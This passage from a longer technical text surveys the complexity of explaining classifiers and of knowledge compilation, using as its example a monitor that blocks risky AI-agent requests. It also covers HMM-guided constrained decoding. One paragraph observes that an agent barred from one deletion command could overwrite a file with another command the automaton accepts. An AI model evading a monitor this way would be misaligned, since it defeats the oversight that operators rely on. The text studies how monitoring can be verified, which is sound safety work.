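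An algorithm can also try every set of $k$ features. With 400 features and $k = 3$, there are about 10.6 million sets, and each is easy to check. With $k = 10$, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with $k$ as the parameter, so probably no algorithm can confine the rapid growth in running time to $k$, as the vertex cover algorithm does.

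### Sorting the features of a perceptron

A perceptron adds up separate contributions, so an algorithm can rank them. For a request that the monitor blocks, let the importance of feature $i$ be the amount the score falls if the feature is flipped, which is $w_i$ if $x_i = 1$ and $-w_i$ if $x_i = 0$. On $e$ the importances are 2, 1, 1 and $-1$. To find the smallest change, the algorithm flips features in decreasing order of importance until the score falls below 3. Flipping $x_1$ lowers it from 4 to 2, so one change is enough. This greedy method always finds the smallest change because no other set of the same size can lower the score further.

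The same order gives a smallest sufficient reason. The algorithm fixes the most important features first and, after each one, computes the lowest score that the free features still allow. With nothing fixed, the lowest score is 0. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ raises it to 2, and then fixing $x_2 = 1$ raises it to 3, which is enough to block. Administrator rights and deletion are therefore a smallest sufficient reason, since swapping either for a less important feature cannot raise the lowest score.

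Ranking doesn't help with counting, because every combination of features matters. Counting the inputs that a perceptron rejects is a knapsack problem, equivalent to counting the selections of weighted items that stay within a weight limit. This problem is #P-complete, but only because the weights may be long numbers. If they are small whole numbers, an algorithm can keep a table of how many selections reach each total and update it one feature at a time. For the monitor, the final table has 1, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 1 selections for the totals 0 to 5. The first three add up to eight, the number of requests that the monitor allows.

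With 400 features and whole-number weights from 0 to 10, there are at most 4,001 possible totals, and filling the table takes about 1.6 million additions. With 30-digit weights, the table could be too large to fill, but Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can still approximate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, however, counting is #P-complete even when the weights are small whole numbers, and approximating the count is also intractable under standard assumptions.

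Perceptrons are strictly more c-interpretable than decision trees for smallest sufficient reasons, so a perceptron is better for someone who must give every blocked agent the shortest possible reason. The ranking reverses for exact counts, so a decision tree is better for someone who needs the exact share of requests that get through, provided that the tree is not too large to store.

### Networks can imitate any Boolean circuit

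The hardness results for ReLU networks all depend on one lemma. Barceló and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can turn any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network with the same outputs. A *Boolean circuit* is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates in which the output of one gate may feed several others.

The construction uses the same ReLU units for NOT and AND as the translation of formulas. It needs no unit for OR, since "$x$ or $y$" is the same as "not (not $x$ and not $y$)". Each layer of a network receives values only from the layer before, so where a wire in the Boolean circuit skips layers, the construction inserts units that copy their input. This works because $\mathrm{relu}(z) = z$ when $z$ is 0 or 1. Connections absent from the Boolean circuit get weight 0. The final unit outputs 1 when $2z - 1 \geq 0$, which is true for $z = 1$ and false for $z = 0$.

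Any difficult question about logical formulas now becomes a question about networks. For example, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when a network gives the same output on every input. An algorithm for checking sufficient reasons could therefore decide whether a formula is true under every assignment, which is a coNP-complete problem. When no features are fixed, counting completions means counting the assignments that make a formula true, which is #P-complete.

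The proof for the minimum-change query starts from vertex cover. Suppose a graph has nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, with edges from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$. The formula "($a$ or $b$) and ($b$ or $c$)" is true when the nodes with value 1 touch every edge. It is false when all three values are 0, and changing $b$ alone makes it true because $b$ touches both edges. In general, changing $k$ values in the all-zero input can alter the output exactly when some $k$ nodes touch every edge of the graph.

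The smallest sufficient reason needs a more elaborate construction. It starts from a formula of the form "this group of conditions holds, or that group holds, or ...", and one of those groups. Deciding whether at most $k$ conditions from the chosen group are enough to make the whole formula true is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Translating the formula directly fails because a network's input also gives values to variables outside the group, and a sufficient reason might include those. Barceló and colleagues therefore make $k+1$ versions of the formula, each with its own copies of the outside variables, and require all the versions to be true. A set of $k$ features cannot include outside variables from every version, so in at least one version, conditions from the chosen group alone must make the formula true.

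These proofs support the common belief that trees are more interpretable than neural networks, since FBDDs have lower complexity on all four queries. The belief that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks holds for every query except exact counting, which is #P-complete for both.

### Shallow and deep networks

The hardness proofs need only a few layers, so classes such as NP cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues separated them for the minimum-change query by treating the number of changes $k$ as a parameter. They use a sequence of parameterized classes, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, defined through Boolean circuits made only of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number in brackets is the maximum number of gates with many inputs allowed on any path through the circuit.

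For networks with $3t + 3$ layers, the query is hard for W(Maj)[$t$] and belongs to W(Maj)[$3t+7$]. The query for 6-layer networks ($t = 1$) is therefore in W(Maj)[10], and the query for 36-layer networks ($t = 11$) is hard for W(Maj)[11]. If W(Maj)[11] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[10], then 6-layer networks are strictly more c-interpretable than 36-layer networks for this query.

Nobody has proved that each W(Maj) class is strictly larger than the one before. The theorem also covers only networks whose weights have a number of digits that grows at most logarithmically with the number of neurons. Because the lower bound of $t$ and the upper bound of $3t+7$ are far apart, the theorem needs 36 layers and cannot compare 6 layers with 12. The theorem is evidence that deeper networks are harder to interpret, but only for one query and a very large difference in depth.

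When $k$ is very small, depth hardly matters. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that an algorithm can try every set of at most $k$ changes for any model that runs in polynomial time. With 400 binary features and $k = 2$, that takes 80,200 runs of the network, whether it has 6 layers or 36.

### Rule lists

Many people find lists of if-then rules as easy to read as decision trees. A *decision list* gives the output of the first rule that matches the input. The monitor fits into four rules and a default:

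1. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are present, block.
2. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are present, block.
3. If $x_1$ and $x_4$ are present, block.
4. If $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are present, block.
5. Otherwise, allow.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares decision lists and six other model classes on nine queries. Several explain one decision, for example by giving the closest inputs with a different output or a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. Others examine the whole model by counting or listing the inputs that receive a given output, or by checking whether a feature is irrelevant, whether an output requires it, or whether increasing it can ever reverse the output.

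All nine queries are tractable on decision trees. For queries with many answers, this means that each successive answer can be found in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, none of the queries is tractable on decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, two kinds of neural network, or formulas that join groups of conditions with "or". By this measure, decision lists are in the same group as neural networks, despite their reputation for being interpretable.

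The result for trees does not contradict the NP-completeness of smallest sufficient reasons, because the "minimum-cardinality explanation" in one of the nine queries is a different object. It is the input obtained by changing as many features as possible from 1 to 0 while keeping the output the same. For the allowed request $(0,1,1,0)$ it is $(0,0,0,0)$, which shows only that the monitor also allows a request with no features present. The smallest sufficient reason for $(0,1,1,0)$ is $\{x_1, x_4\}$, meaning that the monitor allows any request with neither administrator rights nor a network connection.

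Rule lists are hard because a rule applies only where all the earlier ones fail, and these exceptions can encode any formula. For example, suppose a formula requires "$a$ or $b$", "not $a$ or $c$", and so on. Each requirement becomes a rule that outputs 0 when the requirement fails, such as "if $a$ and $b$ are both false, output 0", and the last rule is "otherwise, output 1". The list then outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula can be true.

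Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding even one sufficient reason that needs all of its features remains intractable when every rule has at most a constant number of conditions. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is easier. Their algorithm picks a rule with the other output and makes the changes that the rule requires. If an earlier rule now matches, the algorithm tries each way of breaking one of that rule's conditions, and repeats. With at most $a$ conditions per rule and $k$ changes, there are at most $a^k$ combinations to try for each target rule, or 81 for three conditions and four changes. The search is therefore often feasible for a list of short rules.

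### Ensembles and additive models

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models, usually by a vote. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees. Audemard and colleagues show how a random forest can encode a formula with $k$ requirements. They make one small tree for each requirement and add $k-1$ trees that always output 0. A majority of the $2k-1$ trees is $k$, so the forest outputs 1 only if all the requirements hold.

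Each tree in this forest may test only a few features, so making the trees smaller does not make the forest tractable. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves more generally that queries on ensembles stay intractable even if every member has constant size. Reducing the number of trees does help. Ordyniak and colleagues merge the trees into one by attaching a copy of the next tree to each leaf, as one can to merge a model's tree with a detector's tree. Two trees with 50 leaves each give one tree with at most 2,500 leaves, on which the algorithms for single trees work. With 100 such trees, the bound is about $10^{170}$ leaves.

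By contrast, two linear models are enough to make the queries in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* intractable for an ensemble, even though people regard each model as transparent. If the ensemble outputs 1 only when both perceptrons output 1, the subset-sum problem arises just as it did with one perceptron as the model and another as its detector. Ensembles of neural networks show no comparable jump in complexity because the queries are already as hard for a single network.

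A *generalized additive model* keeps the perceptron's sum but lets each feature contribute through a function of its own:

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1(x_1) + \dots + \beta_n f_n(x_n).$$

As a classifier, an additive model outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0. The perceptron's method of sorting features still works if an algorithm can find the largest and smallest values of each $f_i$. When a feature has only a few possible values, the algorithm can try them all. When $f_i$ is a spline, a curve made of simple polynomial pieces, it can find them with calculus. But some additive models use a neural network for each $f_i$, and if the feature is a real number, finding the network's extreme values is intractable. *Additive Models Explained* works out the consequences, and the following table compares them with the results for ensembles.

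| Query | Ensembles of many trees, or of linear models | Additive models, few values per feature | Additive models, network components, real-valued features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do $k$ changes suffice to alter the output? | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | P | coNP-hard |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
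| How many completions keep the output? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For real-valued features, the tractability results give little support to the reputation of additive models with network components as interpretable. That reputation comes from the user's ability to plot each $f_i$ as a curve. *Additive Models Explained* suggests rounding each feature to a few values, which makes the first three queries tractable. The answers then apply to the deployed system only if it rounds its inputs in the same way.

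The final threshold also affects how hard a query is. *Shapley values* divide a model's output among its features by averaging the effect of revealing each feature's value over all possible orders of revealing them. If an additive model outputs the sum itself, each feature's share depends only on its own $f_i$, and computing it takes polynomial time for splines or features with few values. If the model compares the sum with a threshold, the same query becomes #P-complete. This is true even for the perceptron, whose weights people often read as each feature's contribution to a decision.

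### Explaining all decisions at once

The sufficient reasons discussed so far each explain one decision. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that settles every decision, so inputs that agree on those features always receive the same output. The sets of blocks that Simas computed for the digit classifier are examples. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows that whether such sets are harder to find than explanations of a single output depends on the model class. In the table, a feature is redundant for one decision if it belongs to no sufficient reason that needs all of its features, and globally redundant if it is redundant for every decision. The class $\Pi_2^p$ is to $\Sigma_2^p$ what coNP is to NP.

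| Query | Scope | FBDDs | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Local | P | P | coNP-complete |
| | Global | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | Local | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| | Global | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Local | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | $\Pi_2^p$-complete |
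| | Global | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and networks, the smallest global sufficient reason is easier to find than the smallest local one because there is only one candidate. If $S$ and $T$ are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs $s$ and $t$ agree on the features $S$ and $T$ share, then some input $u$ agrees with $s$ on all of $S$ and with $t$ on all of $T$. The model gives $s$ and $u$ the same output because they agree on $S$, and $u$ and $t$ the same output because they agree on $T$. So the shared features are also a global sufficient reason.

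So dropping unneeded features one at a time ends at the same set in any order, whereas a single decision can have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ different smallest sufficient reasons. For a ReLU network with 400 features, 400 calls to a verifier are enough to find the smallest global sufficient reason, although each call may take a long time. The argument requires the mixed input $u$ to be in the domain. In a log of past requests, $u$ may be missing, which is how $x_1$ and $x_3$ could each seem to explain all of the monitor's decisions.

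Perceptrons show the opposite pattern. In the monitor, $x_4$ has a weight of 1, so it affects the output only if the other features can produce a score of exactly 2, which they can. If the weights were instead 2, 2, 2 and 1 and the threshold were 4, the first three features could produce only even scores, never 3, so the fourth would never affect the output despite its positive weight. With many features and weights many digits long, deciding whether some combination produces exactly the required score is the subset-sum problem again. If the weights are small whole numbers, we can answer the question with the table of totals used for counting.

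Real-valued features remove this obstacle for additive models made of splines, because the other features can then bring the score as close to the threshold as necessary. Any $f_i$ that varies therefore matters somewhere, as long as the model gives both outputs. *Additive Models Explained* finds that global redundancy is tractable for these models with real-valued features but coNP-complete with discrete ones, even if each feature has only a few values. By contrast, restricting features to a few values either makes the other queries on additive models easier or makes no difference.

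For each of the three global queries in the table, perceptrons and ReLU networks are complete for the same class, so adding hidden layers does not raise the worst-case complexity. Linear models therefore deserve their reputation for transparency much more for single decisions than for their overall logic. The monitor's safety query covers many requests but is still easy on a perceptron because it fixes deletion and outside access at one pair of values, whereas a global sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values its features can take.

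## Converting a model into a form that answers questions quickly

A ReLU network and a decision tree can compute the same function, yet many questions that are hard to answer on networks are easy on trees. Someone who has to query a network many times could therefore first convert it into an equivalent form that has faster algorithms. *Knowledge compilation* means converting a logical function once into a form on which chosen queries are tractable. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen such forms. The conversion happens before the queries arrive, so it may take hours or days, but each query afterwards is fast. The answers are exact because the compiled form agrees with the model on every input. However, retraining the model requires compiling it again.

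### Compiling the monitor

Sharing the repeated test of $x_4$ reduced the monitor's decision tree from seven tests to six. A compiler can build the same six-node diagram directly from the weighted sum. It reads the features in order and tracks only how many more points the request needs to reach 3. A request with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = x_3 = 0$ and one with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ both have 2 points and need one more from $x_4$, so the compiler sends them to the same node.

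The result is an OBDD because every path tests the features in the same order. One pass from the bottom up counts the 8 blocked requests.

For each feature, the diagram needs at most one node per possible total, so it stays manageable when the weights are small whole numbers. With 30-digit weights, two partial requests rarely have the same total, so the compiler may be able to merge few nodes. Exact counting is #P-complete for perceptrons but takes one pass over an OBDD, so compilation has to be slow for some perceptrons.

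### The properties that make queries easy

Darwiche and Marquis start from diagrams of AND and OR nodes whose leaves are features or negated features, a format called *negation normal form* (NNF). For example, the monitor blocks a request when

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4),$$

where $\vee$ means "or". Any logical formula has an NNF of similar size, so deciding whether an NNF can ever be true is as hard as satisfiability. The easier forms add restrictions.

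An NNF is *decomposable*, or a DNNF, if the parts joined by an AND never share a feature. An AND can then be true exactly when each of its parts can be true, because the values chosen for one part don't affect the others. In $x_1 \wedge \neg x_1$, which is not decomposable, each part can be true but the whole cannot. One pass from the leaves to the root therefore decides whether a DNNF ever outputs 1. To ask about requests with some features fixed, the algorithm first replaces those features with their values, a step called *conditioning*.

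The monitor's formula is a DNNF, but adding up the shares of its four groups of conditions gives the wrong count because the groups overlap. The groups hold for 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 of all requests, for a total of 7/8, or 14 requests out of 16, but the monitor blocks only 8. A request with all four features, for example, is counted four times because it belongs to every group.

*Determinism* removes the overlap by requiring that no two parts joined by an OR are ever true together. A DNNF with this property is a *d-DNNF*. One for the monitor is

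$$\bigl(x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee (\neg x_2 \wedge (x_3 \vee (\neg x_3 \wedge x_4))))\bigr) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4).$$

An algorithm can now multiply shares at each AND and add them at each OR. The left half holds for 7/16 of all requests and the right half for 1/16, which gives the correct total of 1/2.

Every FBDD is a d-DNNF, since a test of $x_1$ means "$x_1$ and the 1-branch, or not $x_1$ and the 0-branch". An OBDD is an FBDD that fixes the order of the tests. For a given order, each function has exactly one reduced OBDD, so an algorithm can compare two models by comparing their diagrams. In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

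| Query | DNNF | d-DNNF or FBDD | OBDD | OBDDs with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any completion get output 1? | P | P | P | P |
| Does every completion get output 1? | Hard | P | P | P |
| How many completions get output 1? | Hard | P | P | P |
| Do two models agree on every input? | Hard | Unknown | P | P |
| Does one model output 1 wherever another does? | Hard | Hard | Hard | P |

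The last query matters when the company replaces its monitor and wants to know whether the new one blocks everything the old one blocked. The company can check this quickly if it compiles both monitors into OBDDs with the same variable order. For the unknown entry, Darwiche and Marquis point to a randomized polynomial-time method with a small chance of error.

The first two rows affect which function the company should compile. If a DNNF outputs 1 for "block", checking that the monitor blocks every deletion outside the folder means checking that every completion gets output 1, which is hard. If it outputs 1 for "allow", the company only has to check whether any completion gets output 1, which is easy. Turning one DNNF into the other requires negation, which is also hard. With a d-DNNF, either function works because counting the completions that get output 1 answers both questions. Darwiche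 and Marquis left open whether a d-DNNF can always be negated in polynomial time. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) shows that the answer is no for a restricted kind, in which every AND divides the features according to one fixed tree.

Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) prove in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* that if conditioning and the first two queries are tractable on a form, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one contrastive explanation, or one sufficient reason with no unnecessary features. This result covers d-DNNFs, on which Shapley values are also tractable if the features are independent.

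Each extra property tends to make the diagram larger. Darwiche and Marquis call one form at least as *succinct* as another if everything written in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. From most to least succinct, the order is DNNF, d-DNNF, FBDD, OBDD and a plain list of the inputs that get output 1. Parts of this order assume that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct. They advise listing the queries needed and choosing the most succinct form that makes all of them tractable. By this rule, a company that only needs the first three rows of the table should choose d-DNNF over FBDD. They do not require that people can read the result, so whether a huge compiled circuit counts as interpretable is a separate question.

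### Classifiers that researchers have compiled

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compiled *naive Bayes* classifiers, which estimate how far each feature shifts the odds between two classes and treat the features as independent within each class. The shifts add up on a logarithmic scale, so a classifier with binary features behaves like a perceptron. The compiler reads the features in order and merges two partial inputs when every way of filling in the remaining features gives both the same decision.

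This merging limits the size of the diagram. After $i$ of $n$ binary features, there are at most $2^i$ partial inputs. The remaining features can add at most $2^{n-i}$ different amounts to the score, so only about that many groups of partial inputs need separate nodes. The limit on the diagram's width is therefore highest halfway down, at about $2^{n/2}$ nodes. For 16 features that is 256, but for 400 it is $2^{200}$, far too many to store.

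In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) compiled a classifier into an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). The classifier predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes, with 91.0% accuracy. The OBDD has 630 nodes, whereas a full decision tree would have 65,535 tests. The classifier predicts "Republican" for 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records. They also computed all 506 minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of votes that settle the prediction regardless of the other votes and from which no vote can be dropped. The shortest contain nine votes, so no set of eight votes settles the prediction.

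Shih and colleagues also report that this classifier is not *monotone*, which means that changing a "no" vote to "yes" can move the prediction in either direction. For a security monitor, monotonicity would mean that adding a risky feature never turns a block into an allow. An algorithm can check monotonicity on an OBDD in time quadratic in the diagram's size. These results cover every possible voting record, including those that no politician has had. With only 16 features, though, the researchers could have listed every input instead, so the example illustrates how compilation works but is weak evidence that it is needed.

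They also prove that compiling naive Bayes classifiers into OBDDs is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The numbers become the weights of a classifier that adds a number if its feature is present and subtracts it otherwise, so an input that scores zero corresponds to an equal division. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the score, so exactly half the inputs score above zero unless an equal division exists. Counting those inputs is fast on an OBDD, so a fast compiler would solve the division problem quickly.

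Neural networks are harder to compile because the output of one layer feeds into the next. Most work has used *binarized* networks, whose weights and hidden outputs take only two values. A neuron in such a network gives a positive output when at least $k$ of its $n$ inputs, some of them negated, are 1. An OBDD for this condition has at most $k(n-k+1)$ nodes, or about 40,000 for 400 inputs and $k = 200$. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds these diagrams and combines them layer by layer for a chosen region of inputs, such as the images that differ from a given image in a few pixels.

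Their tool handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. An earlier method, which learned the diagram by querying the network, was limited to about 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues could count exactly how many images in a region the network misclassifies, and into which classes. Their exact counting was 5 to 1,340 times faster than an approximate method based on SAT solvers. Exact counts can reveal differences that accuracy does not measure. Researchers who compiled two highly accurate networks trained on the same handwritten digits found that their robustness differed greatly.

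The guarantees apply only to the binarized network, and only within the chosen region. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that rounding a network's weights can destroy properties that held before, so a company that proves something about the binarized network has to deploy that network.

### Functions with no small diagram

The size of an OBDD can depend exponentially on the order in which it tests features. Suppose that for each of 200 commands, a monitor has one feature for whether the agent requested it and another for whether company policy forbids it. The monitor blocks if any command is both requested and forbidden. An OBDD that tests the two features for each command one after the other needs only 400 nodes. If it tests all the request features first, it needs at least $2^{200}$ nodes, because each possible set of requested commands needs its own node. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

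Some functions require a large OBDD whatever the feature order. One is the *hidden weighted bit* function, which counts the features that are present and outputs the value of the feature whose index equals that count. If 37 of 400 features are present, the output is $x_{37}$, and if none are, it is 0. A ReLU network with 1,200 hidden units can compute this function for 400 features, but an OBDD would need at least $2^{79}$ nodes, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$.

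To see why, consider the point at which the diagram has read 240 of the 400 features, in any order. Features 41 to 200 and 201 to 360 make up 320 of the 400, so at least 160 of the 240 belong to these two ranges, and at least 80 belong to one of them. Suppose 80 belong to the first range. At least half of the $2^{80}$ ways to set them have no more than 40 ones, and setting some of the other features already read to 1 brings each of these to exactly 40 ones.

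If two of these partial inputs differ on some feature $i$ among the 80, setting $i - 40$ of the unread features to 1 raises both totals to $i$. The function then outputs $x_i$, which differs between the two inputs, so they must reach separate nodes in the diagram. The same argument works for the second range with 200 ones instead of 40.

*Sentential decision diagrams* (SDDs), a more succinct form that comes between OBDDs and d-DNNFs, avoid this particular blow-up. Each step in an SDD branches on several mutually exclusive formulas instead of testing one feature. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (Bova, 2016) gives a polynomial-size SDD for the hidden weighted bit function. The main queries that are tractable on OBDDs are also tractable on SDDs.

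Even DNNFs, the most succinct form in the table, are too large for some functions. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) proves that some short formulas, made of requirements such as "$a$ or $b$" joined by AND, have only exponentially large DNNFs. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions. Any such formula translates into a ReLU network of similar size, so some modestly sized networks have no small DNNF, d-DNNF, SDD or OBDD. Approximation does not always help either, since *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (2020) gives functions for which every non-trivial d-DNNF approximation is exponentially large.

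A query can be easy to answer even when the function is hard to compile. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) studies *matching* constraints, which allow a set of edges in a graph only if no two of them share a node. For example, each agent may use at most one machine, and each machine may serve at most one agent. If every edge has its own probability, an algorithm can find the most probable allowed set in polynomial time, even though no DNNF of polynomial size represents the constraint.

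### Why no compiled form works for every network

The exponential bounds concern particular kinds of diagram, but an argument that Darwiche and Marquis credit to Selman and Kautz (1996) and to Cadoli and Donini (1997) makes it very unlikely that a better kind exists. The argument applies to every possible data structure, however long compilation takes.

A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins three features or negated features with OR. For $n$ variables, there are $8\binom{n}{3}$ possible clauses with three different variables. Consider a network with one input $p_c$ for each possible clause $c$, which is 1 if the formula contains that clause, and $n$ more inputs for an assignment $y$. For each clause, the network has one hidden unit,

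$$h_c = \mathrm{relu}(p_c - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the value of the $j$-th item in the clause, equal to $y_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - y_i$ for a negated one. The unit outputs 1 if the formula contains the clause and the assignment makes all three items false. Otherwise it outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when $-\sum_c h_c \geq 0$, which means that the assignment satisfies the whole formula. For 100 variables, it has 1,293,600 hidden units, and in general its size grows roughly as $n^3$.

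Suppose every network had a compiled form of polynomial size on which the query "does any completion get output 1?" took polynomial time. Let $D_n$ be the compiled form of the network for $n$ variables. An algorithm could then decide whether a formula can be true by fixing the inputs $p_c$ to match the formula, leaving $y$ free and running the query on $D_n$. The same $D_n$ would work for every formula with $n$ variables.

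Complexity theorists call a string like $D_n$ *advice*. The class *P/poly* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length, where the advice may depend only on the input's length. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, all of NP would be in P/poly if the universal compiler existed.

Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if an algorithm could solve NP-complete problems quickly using a short advice string $D$ for each input size. Take a question of the form "for every $x$, is there a $y$ that passes a given quick test?" With the right $D$, an algorithm can find such a $y$ one digit at a time by checking after each digit whether a solution still exists. The question therefore becomes "is there a $D$ such that, for every $x$, the $y$ found with $D$ passes the test?" The new question starts with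 "there is" instead of "for every", so $\Pi_2^p$ would equal $\Sigma_2^p$, and every higher level would collapse into them. Most complexity theorists consider this collapse very unlikely.

Assuming P ≠ NP would not be enough here. It rules out a compiler that always runs in polynomial time, but $D_n$ might be small and still take centuries to find. The argument needs the stronger assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, which nobody has proved. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a related statement about size, Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, on November 23, 2026. The conjecture is that no polynomial-size diagram of additions and multiplications computes the *permanent* of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. Aaronson describes the conjecture as a long-standing warm-up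 for P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle the assumption about P/poly.

The argument rules out a compiler that succeeds on every network, but the network in the proof was built to contain a satisfiability problem. A monitor trained on real requests might still compile well. The company can only find out by trying, and if the compiler runs out of memory, the company learns little about whether a smaller form exists.

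### Probabilistic circuits

A d-DNNF can also compute probabilities if its leaves have weights. Suppose that agents have administrator rights in 10% of requests, delete files in 50%, go outside their folder in 20% and use the network in 30%, and that these features are independent. Multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR shows that the monitor blocks only 9.9% of requests, although it blocks half of the possible inputs. Of the requests that delete files outside the folder, it allows $0.9 \times 0.7 = 63\%$, compared with 25% when all completions are equally likely.

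*Probabilistic circuits* generalize this calculation. They represent a probability distribution as a diagram of sums and products, with simple distributions at the leaves. Each product joins parts that share no variables, as in a DNNF, and each sum is a weighted average of distributions over the same variables. Because of these two properties, one pass through the diagram gives the exact probability of any partial input.

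A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is one such model for text. It generates one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, moving between hidden states. The probabilities of each token and of the next state depend only on the current state. A language model's next token may depend on the entire text so far, which makes some simple questions very hard to answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), the probability that a language model's text satisfies a logical constraint is often provably hard even to approximate.

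On an HMM, the calculation is short. Suppose the constraint is a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), a device that reads one token at a time, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects the text at the end. A DFA can check, for example, whether a command contains a forbidden word. Let $g_t(z,s)$ be the probability that the finished text of $n$ tokens is acceptable, given that after $t$ tokens the HMM is in state $z$ and the DFA in state $s$. Then

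$$g_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_x P(x \mid z')\, g_{t+1}(z', \delta(s,x)),$$

where $\delta(s,x)$ is the DFA's next state after token $x$. At the end, $g_n(z,s)$ is 1 if the DFA accepts and 0 otherwise. All texts that reach the same pair of states share one value, just as partial requests with the same total share a node in the monitor's diagram. With 1,000 HMM states and 10 DFA states, there are 10,000 values to compute at each position.

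### Language models guided by a tractable model

To use this with a language model, researchers *distil* it into an HMM, which means training the HMM to imitate its text. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) gives the rule that two such systems, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G, use to choose each token under a constraint $\alpha$:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \propto P_{\mathrm{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P_{\mathrm{HMM}}(\alpha \mid x_t, x_{<t}).$$

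The language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the HMM estimates how likely that token is to lead to text that satisfies the constraint. The system multiplies the two probabilities and chooses tokens in proportion to the results. Suppose an agent's language model gives "remove" a probability of 0.6 and "list" 0.4, while the HMM estimates that the finished command will satisfy the constraint with probability 0.1 after "remove" and 0.9 after "list". The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the system writes "list" six times out of seven.

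*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves that every text such a system returns satisfies the constraint, even if the system's estimates about the rest of the text are inaccurate. The constraints in this paper are nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states for the same token. The guarantee holds because nothing is left to estimate when the system chooses the last token, so any token that doesn't complete an acceptable text gets probability zero. The theorem requires at least one token to have positive probability at every step, since otherwise the system gets stuck and returns nothing. Poor estimates can still lead to awkward or unlikely text.

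*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the exact calculation on HMMs to automata with a stack, a form of memory that can track nested structures such as brackets. Such constraints can enforce the format of a command, but they still apply only to its text. An agent forbidden to write one deletion command might use a different command to overwrite the file, and the automaton would accept that unless its designer had anticipated it.

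The guarantee covers the combined system, and the language model alone may still write forbidden text. The exact probabilities describe only the HMM. Suppose the two models' probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point for any set of texts, which would be an extremely close match. If the HMM gives a forbidden command a probability of one in a million, the language model might still write it about once in a hundred times. Safety queries usually concern rare behaviour, and exact answers from a distilled model are weak evidence about rare behaviour in the original. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a neural network to adapt the HMM to the text so far. This can improve the estimates, but the exact answers still describe only the HMM.

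No automaton can check properties such as style or safety. *TRACE Back from the Future* replaces the logical constraint with a classifier that scores texts for the property, and uses the HMM to compute the expected score of possible continuations. The system steers towards texts that the classifier rates highly, but no final step rules out every unsafe text. Errors can come from either the classifier or the HMM.

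## Computing explanations that are provably correct

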